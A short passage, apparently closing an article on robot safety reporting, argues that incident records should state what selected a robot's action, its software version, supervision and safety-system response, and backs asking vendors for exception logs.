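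A regulator could not use these sources to check whether symbolic robots injure fewer people per hour than learned ones. Reports could easily include the missing details: what selected the action, which software version was running, whether a person was supervising, and whether a separate safety system responded. Hours of operation would have to come from the manufacturers, who already collect them. Until this information is reported, buyers have to ask for it, and Neely's advice to request the vendor's log of exceptions is sound. For a robot like AGIBOT's cleaner, that log should include how long the robot was outside before anyone noticed.
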